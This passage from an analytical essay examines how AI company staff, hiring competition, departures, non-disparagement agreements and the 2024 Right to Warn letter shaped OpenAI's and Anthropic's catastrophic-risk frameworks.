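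In its October announcement, OpenAI listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a danger. ARC Evals used the same phrase and abbreviation, ARA, for a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. OpenAI therefore took at least some of its vocabulary from the group that had inspired Anthropic's policy, though the announcement didn't credit ARC Evals. OpenAI may also have been responding to Anthropic, which had published the RSP five weeks earlier.

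Madry said the whole company had helped shape the section on governance. That is good evidence of staff involvement, though he was the manager in charge and did not say what anyone changed. The framework would create the Safety Advisory Group, with members from product and research as well as the three safety teams. When someone in the audience objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias, Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger. He said OpenAI would take outside advice, but he did not promise outsiders seats in the group.

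Like Anthropic, OpenAI left present harms out of its framework. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), which Mądry gave to a United States Senate forum on 6 December, mentions bias among the company's other work and describes its work on catastrophic risk as another way of keeping the July promises.

OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a 27-page beta, on 18 December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would score each danger as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. If it couldn't bring a danger below critical, it had to stop developing the model. The chief executive would make the everyday decisions, and the board could overrule him. A month earlier, the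 board had fired him, and most employees had threatened to quit unless he was reinstated and the board resigned.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity rather than to investors. On paper, at least, this gave the board a stronger check on management than any that Google's employees had won.

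The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and so did three senior researchers, including Madry. By Sunday the board had appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The letter had about 500 signatures at the start of the day, and by a widely reported count, 738 of roughly 770 employees (96%) had soon signed it. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept his seat.

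The Maven petition at Google had attracted about 5% of the workforce and took two months to succeed. OpenAI's staff succeeded in two days, and they reversed a decision that had already taken effect, which Gebru's supporters had failed to do. A few hundred people at Google could refuse a project, but almost everyone at OpenAI was prepared to leave at once, and Microsoft was offering to hire them as a group. Their departure would have left the board with almost no staff.

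It's less clear what the employees were defending. They may have been loyal to Altman and angry at directors who wouldn't explain themselves. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Even employees who cared about safety could have found that alarming.

Employees may also have signed the letter for financial reasons. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Many employees stood to gain life-changing sums. This doesn't prove that they signed for the money, but anyone who treats the letter as a vote on principle has to account for this incentive.

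Some employees may have signed because their colleagues were signing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that employees had been given a choice between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. She had good reason to play down the staff's support for Altman. But 96% of employees signed, so the few who held out were easy to identify, and that alone would make the letter a poor measure of what employees privately thought.

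Many outsiders saw a fight between safety and profit, and some evidence supports that view. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. He had also criticised her over a paper she co-wrote that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude. But the interim chief executive said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, lawyers hired by the new board concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the removal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers worked for the side that won, but the old board had not named a dangerous product or a missed test either.

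Madry, who was writing OpenAI's catastrophic-risk framework, resigned in protest when the board removed Altman, then returned to finish it. His resignation is also evidence against the view that the dispute set safety staff against everyone else. Some safety researchers may have agreed with the directors, but most evidently signed the letter too.

### Did the revolt shape the framework?

The revolt can't be the reason OpenAI wrote a framework, because the company had announced the Preparedness team three weeks earlier. Employees didn't ask for capability thresholds, tests or safeguards in their letter either. The revolt could have affected the governance section, which Madry was still finishing in December, but no participant has described such a change, and the resulting arrangement is fairly conventional.

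Government pressure explains OpenAI's framework better than Anthropic's. OpenAI linked its Preparedness team to the White House promises and the British summit from the start, and *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still presented the framework alongside the company's summit commitments. A rival had also just shown what such a document could look like. But neither governments nor competitors could decide where OpenAI drew the line between high and critical risk. Madry's team wrote the framework, so staff probably had a good deal of influence on its contents, though management had hired them to write it and nobody had to protest.

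The revolt mattered more for how far anyone could rely on the framework. The framework let the board overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model, but after November 2023, any director considering this had to ask whether the staff would accept it.

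## Competition to hire and keep alignment researchers

OpenAI's employees got Altman back because nearly all of them were prepared to leave at once. Researchers may also be able to influence a company's safety policy without organising anything, simply by choosing where to work. The argument runs as follows:

- Alignment researchers are scarce, and their work makes products better.
- They prefer employers with credible safety policies.
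- They can change jobs easily.
- A company with a weak policy will therefore lose people it needs, until its managers match the policies of the companies that are hiring them.

Some evidence supports each premise. The conclusion is less certain, because a company can also keep its researchers with money or with a policy that only sounds strict.

### The "race to the top"

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei described hiring as part of his "race to the top". His example was interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic worked on it for years before it had any commercial use, and the work attracted recruits. Amodei said he asked these recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that other companies soon had interpretability teams. He also thought some rivals copied Anthropic to avoid looking irresponsible,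 a motive unrelated to hiring.

He named no company that had changed its mind this way, and the story makes his own strategy look good. OpenAI also had an interpretability team, led by Chris Olah, before he left to co-found Anthropic, so OpenAI's later work in the field partly replaced what it had lost. An interpretability team is also cheap to copy. Managers can please recruits by paying for a few dozen researchers, but they give up far more if they promise to stop training a model.

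Amodei made a broader claim about frameworks at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, saying that Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy and that "within a few months of when we did, the other companies all followed suit". Google DeepMind actually took eight months, and Meta took more than a year. Amodei presented this as Anthropic setting an example. That is possible, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them. Shared pressure from regulators could also explain them, and the British government's request and the Seoul agreement are both consistent with that explanation.

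### Why companies want alignment researchers

Alignment research can make a model more useful as well as safer. In 2022, OpenAI researchers including Jan Leike published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's rankings of its answers. Testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. BTW Media credits Leike with a part in InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a company that loses a researcher like him also loses product expertise.

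AI companies work hard to find alignment researchers. According to SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, 9.2% of staff at six leading AI developers work in recruiting or human resources, a higher share than at the big technology companies.

A researcher who studies how to control future AI systems may not improve a company's current products. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team suggests that researchers who do this work can have little bargaining power.

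### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced the team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In the same post, it invited applications, including from machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI evidently thought that an expensive safety promise would attract good researchers. The invitation also shows that a company can increase the supply of alignment researchers by recruiting other specialists into the field, although those specialists are scarce too.

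OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" was vaguer than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of it.

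*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Five of the six said the shortage worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence over the budget. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. All spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI could have meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it disbanded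 the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024.

A promise made to attract recruits only has to be credible until they accept the job. After joining, the researchers could complain or leave, and Leike eventually did both, citing a shortage of computing power among his reasons. OpenAI could have tried to keep him by giving his team more chips, but its managers apparently thought the chips were more useful elsewhere.

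### Three moves from OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 to lead a team working on much the same problem. His case fits the hiring argument best, since his work was useful to products, he objected publicly to his employer's priorities, and he went straight to a rival with a stronger reputation for safety.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped turn its models into ChatGPT, also left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) listed him among the safety researchers leaving OpenAI. Schulman himself said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more technical work, and that he was not leaving because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. He may have said this out of politeness to former colleagues, but his account doesn't support the idea that a weak policy drove him out. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab,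 a start-up too new to have a safety record.

Andrea Vallone left OpenAI in January 2026 to join Anthropic's alignment team under Leike. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or emotional dependence on it. That work addresses a present harm, so Anthropic evidently appeals even to researchers who don't work on catastrophic risk. Vallone may also have wanted to work with Leike. If so, each such hire makes the next one easier, whatever the company's written policy is.

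None of these moves can have caused the first frameworks at rival companies. OpenAI had already published its framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in the same month that Leike left. OpenAI's managers might have feared such losses in 2023, since Anthropic's founders had left less than three years earlier, but there would be little evidence of this unless somebody wrote it down or later talks about it.

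### Data on who stays and who leaves

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), which found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, more than at any of its main rivals. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

Two later sets of figures also favour Anthropic. OODA Loop reported SignalFire's summer 2025 count of how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) includes a similar count by Zeki Data, a British firm, covering only researchers and advanced engineers.

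| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost, 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

Both firms rank Anthropic first, but they differ widely on the size of its lead. They count different jobs, and both rely on public information. SignalFire's retention figures, for example, come from LinkedIn profiles, which users write themselves and don't always update. Neither firm separates alignment researchers from other staff. So the figures show that Anthropic is good at attracting and keeping technical staff, but not whether its safety policy contributes much to that.

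There are reasons to doubt that it does. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the 80% refers to people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, before it published the RSP. They may have joined because of the founders' reputation for caution, and the RSP may have helped keep them, but it can't have attracted them. SignalFire itself attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, an open intellectual culture and Claude's popularity among developers, and doesn't list safety policy.

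DeepMind also kept almost as many of its people as Anthropic did, although it was slower to publish a framework. Contracts might be part of the reason. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were holding on to researchers with strict non-compete clauses as well as high pay. Such clauses are generally void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but not in Britain, where DeepMind is. Researchers in London may therefore find it harder to change jobs than the hiring argument assumes. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) also named Netflix among the companies that were best at keeping top engineers, and Netflix has no catastrophic-risk framework.

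The 8-to-1 ratio may partly reflect company size, since a larger company has more people to lose. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and all of them were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The remaining gap probably reflects a preference for Anthropic, but a ratio doesn't show how many people moved. The Pragmatic Engineer ranks Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, and OpenAI isn't on the list. Stripe is a payments company, so engineers who leave it for Anthropic aren't choosing between two catastrophic-risk frameworks.

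In the newest evidence, Zeki reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, but only about two by the summer of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the last 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of rivals' pay, the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration about Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's researchers added that stricter rules on publishing research might have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If DeepMind wanted to stop these losses, it would probably raise pay or relax the publishing rules long before rewriting its Frontier Safety Framework.

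### The pay offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited researchers for a new laboratory. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that offers of that size were rare. Several OpenAI researchers accepted, among them Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. That July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave OpenAI a C for its safety practices and Meta a D, so by that measure the researchers moved to a company with a worse safety record. Their recruitment shows how much a company can offer people it wants, but most of them built models rather than working on safety, so their choice is weak evidence of what an alignment researcher would do.

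Amodei refused to match Meta's offers and said that many of his employees had turned them down. If so, they gave up a great deal of money to stay, and Anthropic's mission may well have been one of the reasons. Their shares were another reason. OODA Loop put Anthropic's value at $170 billion around the time of Meta's campaign, and Dubach puts it at $380 billion less than a year later, so an employee who stayed only for the money would also have done well.

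### An invented example of a company's choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company employs 40 alignment researchers and that losing one costs it $10 million in recruitment and delayed work. Twenty-eight will stay whatever happens. Ten will leave unless the company has at least a basic framework, with tests and capability thresholds. The other two will leave unless it has a strict one, with a pause pledge and outside inspection. A basic framework costs $30 million a year, and a strict one costs $150 million because it delays products.

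| Policy | Cost of the policy | Researchers who leave | Cost of losing them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 12 | $120 million | $120 million |
| Basic framework | $30 million | 2 | $20 million | $50 million |
| Strict framework | $150 million | 0 | $0 | $150 million |

The company chooses the basic framework, and without the researchers it would have no policy. But the strict framework costs $120 million more than the basic one and keeps only two more people, so the company would choose it only if losing each of them cost more than $60 million. Competition for staff leads the company to the cheapest policy that keeps most of its researchers, which can be much weaker than the policy that would make its models safe.

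The company could also pay researchers to stay instead of adopting a framework. Suppose a bonus of $2 million would persuade any of the 12 to stay without one. If the managers know who the 12 are, they can keep all of them for $24 million, which is less than the basic framework costs. If they don't know, they have to pay all 40 researchers a total of $80 million, and the framework is cheaper. Employees who don't say what they would leave over are therefore harder to buy off individually, but their managers also have less reason to expect them to leave.

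The example assumes that researchers can tell a strict framework from a basic one, which is difficult from outside the company and often from inside. OpenAI's own team couldn't work out what the company's 20% compute promise meant. If impressive wording is enough to keep researchers who want a strict framework, the company has no reason to adopt one.

### When safety researchers gather at one company

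Now suppose a stricter rival hires 10 of the 12 researchers who cared about policy. The first company has 30 researchers left, and only two would leave if it had no framework. Losing those two would cost $20 million, while the framework costs $30 million, so the company saves $10 million by scrapping it. The departures put pressure on the company while they are happening, but afterward the pressure is weaker than it was before anyone left.

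Hirschman argued that people are less likely to push for change within an organization when they can easily leave it. Anthropic's success in hiring may have weakened internal pressure at OpenAI and DeepMind in this way. That loss may be worth it if the researchers get more done at Anthropic, or if other companies adopt what Anthropic develops, as Amodei hopes. Companies can adopt published research more easily than a promise to pause, because copying the promise means accepting the same risk of delay.

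The concentration of alignment researchers at the strictest company could eventually weaken the pressure on that company too. Its researchers can't credibly threaten to leave for a rival with a better policy if no rival has one. If their employer loosens its framework, they can argue against the change, move to a non-profit or a government institute, or start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did.

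## 2024: departures from OpenAI and the Right to Warn letter

Almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023 but then stayed. In 2024 many of the company's safety staff did leave, usually one or two at a time, and several kept campaigning from outside. They helped change employment contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic, but had much less effect on the rules about which models a company may train or release.

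### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, who gave his account of the firing on a podcast in June.

The dispute involved two documents. One was a memo raising concerns about OpenAI's security, which Aschenbrenner sent to the board after a major security incident. According to his account in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. The other document was a set of notes on the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said the notes contained sensitive information. He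 denies this, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In remarks quoted by NDTV, he said the company had also told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

Both reasons could be true. Aschenbrenner admits he shared the notes, and a company can reasonably object to that. But the board's job was to supervise OpenAI's managers, so writing to it was about the most orderly way for an employee to complain. If his account is accurate, OpenAI gave him a warning for writing to the board and later fired him partly for the same reason. He also says OpenAI questioned him about his team's loyalty. Colleagues who heard about this had good reason to wonder whether they could safely complain inside the company.

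### The end of the Superalignment team

William Saunders, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 before April, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, also quit. Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their resignations on 14 May.

Leike at first posted only "I resigned". He then explained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). After OpenAI dissolved the team, some of its members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo later gave a similar reason for leaving. In a thread quoted in Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, he wrote that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its models improved, and that people began to resign when they realised it wouldn't.

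Later in May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on all its projects. The timing suggests it was responding to the departures. But Leike had complained about priorities and computing power, and recommendations don't directly change either.

### The exit agreements

Few of the people who left had spoken as openly as Leike, probably because of the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, made its terms public on 17 May. The agreement banned signatories from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

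Vested equity is pay in shares that an employee has already earned, and OpenAI was threatening to take it back from departing staff who refused to stay silent. Many companies instead offer departing staff an extra payment for their silence, which leaves a person who refuses no worse off than before.

Altman replied the next day, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. However, the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. Altman also said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported on documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

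On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that "most" might exclude prominent safety researchers, and that anyone still under the ban couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to address this by listing former employees who might still be under such an agreement and removing those who reported they were free to speak.

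Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, was among those who reported a recent release from OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement could therefore have restricted what a leading outside tester of AI models was free to say about the company.

OpenAI backed down six days after Piper's report, the clearest success for staff pressure in 2024. Someone had shown her the agreement, and Bloomberg reported that employees raised concerns after her story appeared. They had reason to object even if they didn't care about catastrophic risk, because anyone who owned shares could face the same terms on leaving. The dispute was therefore about pay as well as free speech.

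### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former employees. The five who gave their names were Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to DeepMind and was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

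The signatories were few compared with the 738 OpenAI employees who had demanded Altman's return, and most had already left the company. They couldn't credibly threaten to stop its work, so they had to rely on publicity.

The Right to Warn letter said that AI could entrench existing inequalities, spread manipulation and misinformation, or escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. It argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' dangers that outsiders don't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments could require the companies to share only some of this information, and the public had no right to any of it. The letter argued that until governments supervised the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking.

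The signatories said whistleblower law didn't solve this problem because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. If a company releases a model after rushed testing and no law requires better tests, an employee who reveals this might not be protected.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned.
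2. Current and former employees would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism, including in public, provided that employees protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem had failed.

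The last principle held that employees should remain free to go to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process. After that, they would use the process first.

All four principles concern employees' rights. The signatories didn't ask for lower capability thresholds, better tests or a promise to pause, so a company could have accepted every demand without changing its rules on dangerous models.

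OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Stars and Stripes. Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### Was the letter about the wrong subject?

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected the Right to Warn letter to warn about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled to find it discussing regulation and contracts. He thought the signatories were talented enough to recover from any financial loss, so they should simply say what they knew.

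The letter mentions the harms he lists, but only in one sentence. The signatories' reasoning also suggests an answer to his main complaint. Outside experts could already give general warnings about AI, and the companies themselves had done so. Insiders could add details about particular models, tests and decisions, which confidentiality agreements cover.

Hammond's appeal to courage is less convincing. People often don't realize what they are giving up when they sign such an agreement, and Nanda later said this had happened to him at Anthropic. Public safety would also be fragile if it depended on someone being willing to lose several million dollars.

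Still, Hammond had a point, because the signatories gave no example of a dangerous decision and readers couldn't judge how alarming the hidden information was. People with different worries may also have found it easier to support an argument about rights. The demands covered "risk-related" concerns in general, so an employee who had found discrimination in a product could have used the same protections as one who feared a biological weapon.

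### What happened to the demands

By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had met some of the demands, often through steps they had taken before the letter appeared.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism and no threat to earned pay | Released most former staff and promised not to cancel vested equity on 23 May | Began removing non-disparagement terms on 1 June and added a promise to the RSP in October |
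| Anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body | Announced an internal hotline in March | Had an internal reporting process by 20 May |
| Open criticism in public | Said it supported rigorous debate | Promised that contracts would not discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No matching promise | No matching promise |

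OpenAI's board announced its anonymous hotline after the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. The company later published its policy on raising concerns, so outsiders can at least examine the procedure. The hotline doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a complaint, and it isn't the independent channel the signatories wanted.

OpenAI's release of former staff, its hotline and its safety committee all came before the letter, so the letter did not cause them. Staff pressure could still have contributed, because some of the same people had been objecting for months. The letter was probably the most visible part of this longer dispute. It may have influenced legislators more than managers, since legislators could act on its argument about gaps in whistleblower law.

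### Anthropic's agreements

When Nanda signed the letter, he was still bound by a secret agreement not to criticise Anthropic, where he had worked for six months before leaving in mid-2022. He later explained in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had accepted a cash payment in return for promising not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. He had no shares that Anthropic could threaten to take away, and the company paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The contract allowed him to report crimes, regulatory breaches and anything else covered by British whistleblower law, but not to publicly criticise a lawful decision that he considered dangerous.

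The agreements became public that summer, when a critic claimed in an online discussion that Anthropic had been using concealed non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, replied that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would let anyone who had signed such an agreement say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. But the clause that Nanda published plainly required him to keep the "terms and existence" of his agreement confidential.

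Anthropic released Nanda from both promises when he asked. His main criticism was that the company might be worsening the race to build more capable models and hadn't explained its position clearly enough. He remained broadly a fan of the company and said he would seriously consider returning.

McCandlish said the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and asked readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers". Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Piper's report about OpenAI and three days before the letter, but told the public only after someone accused it. The timing makes the scandal at OpenAI the most likely trigger, though McCandlish didn't say that pressure had caused the change.

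### The RSP of October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, commits the company not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement that did include non-disparagement terms would still allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the terms existed.

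The clause closely matches the letter's first demand. The signatories hadn't asked for its last part, about disclosing the terms, but critics of Anthropic's agreements had demanded that over the summer. These matches are unusually good evidence that outside pressure, including from a former employee, influenced the text of a framework.

Anthropic had already promised anonymous reporting of concerns in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024, the company said it was working on a new version of the RSP and announced that employees could now report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. A reader of the post welcomed the anonymous reporting but asked about reports to governments, which the signatories of the Right to Warn letter also wanted.

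In the more detailed October text, Anthropic promised to protect people who reported breaches from retaliation, and to provide a route to the board for complaints about the officer. An employee had explained during the summer that people could submit reports through an outside company's platform, from a private device or after leaving Anthropic, but the reports went to someone at Anthropic. The policy didn't provide a channel to regulators or an independent organisation, and it didn't protect people who published confidential information.

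Anthropic also promised to share summaries of its test results and safeguards with ordinary staff, and fuller versions with a smaller group. The signatories hadn't asked for this, but it may be as useful as the reporting line, because employees need to see test results before they can object to them.

Anthropic changed its thresholds and tests in the same document, and some of these changes weakened the policy:

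- A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. It became a checkpoint that would lead to further testing.
- Anthropic added a threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development.
- The longest interval between full tests of improvements made after a model's initial training rose from three months to six.
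- Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin in effective compute, because it thought the science was too immature to support a precise figure.

In its list of changes, the company doesn't mention the letter, the departures from OpenAI or any demand by its own employees. It does say that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing. The people who ran the tests probably had some influence on this change, since they knew best how the schedule worked in practice. If so, staff helped loosen a framework, perhaps for good reasons.

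OpenAI didn't revise its thresholds until April 2025, so the main gains from the 2024 campaign at both companies were in employees' rights. Those rights could affect thresholds later if someone uses them to expose a bad test or a broken promise, but that depends on the companies having employees who want to object.

### How many people were left to object

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term safety of AGI, and that only about 16 remained by August. This was one former employee's estimate, and it didn't cover staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Those who had left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman.

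"It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Because people left separately, OpenAI could absorb each departure without making concessions. If 14 specialists had together threatened to leave unless OpenAI met a particular demand, its managers would have had to weigh that demand against losing nearly half the group.

These departures weakened voice inside the company, much as Hirschman predicted. Kokotajlo said colleagues focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised, and that people who tried to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect". He also warned that those who remained would tend to adopt the majority's view of what was reasonable. But leaving allowed some people to speak publicly. Of the letter's 11 signatories from OpenAI, seven no longer worked there, including all five who gave their names. As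 outsiders, they no longer saw the company's test results or sat in its meetings.

Some prominent researchers would say OpenAI lost little from the departures. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the danger of AI to humanity overhyped, according to Goldman. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

Kokotajlo also gave rare testimony about the frameworks' origins. He described a plan "as of 2022", shared by OpenAI and others in the industry, to study the long-term risks of AGI and get companies to promise in advance how they would respond if models crossed dangerous thresholds. The results would then serve as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, a betrayal of this plan. The plan closely resembles the idea METR published in 2023, and his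 account suggests that some people at OpenAI wanted a framework well before the British government asked for one. However, he was recalling this two years later and after a bitter departure, so his account needs support from other participants.

The Preparedness team also lost its leader that summer, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on reasoning, The Information reported. The company called it a bigger role, but a person who had seen the announcement thought it looked less prominent. Mądry stayed at OpenAI, but the team no longer had the manager who knew its framework best.

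Product deadlines can also undermine a framework. OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May, according to sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). The rights employees won that year would not have given them more time, though a protected employee might have been more willing to complain about the short testing period.

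### Miles Brundage's departure

On 23 October, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He led the AGI Readiness team, which advised the company and policymakers on preparing for AGI. He said OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members elsewhere. He wanted to publish with fewer restrictions and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if they came from outside the industry. Meyer suggested that he may also have left because OpenAI had gradually given parts of his job to more senior hires. The same article covers Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left OpenAI over copyright.

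Brundage was more conciliatory than Leike or Kokotajlo. He showed Altman a draft of his announcement and criticized the industry in general. He wrote that companies cut corners on preventing both biased or false outputs and catastrophes, partly because they have no good way to prove to one another that they are being careful. He thought regulation could help. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

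OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because it might compromise his independence or seem to. He still encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI, as long as they understood that their words and actions would help shape its culture.

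## 2024 and 2025: frameworks spread and whistleblower law follows

Safety staff helped write the first frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a company might not need such staff to publish one. If safety staff were the main cause of the frameworks, companies that employed few of them should have published late, published weaker frameworks, or published none.

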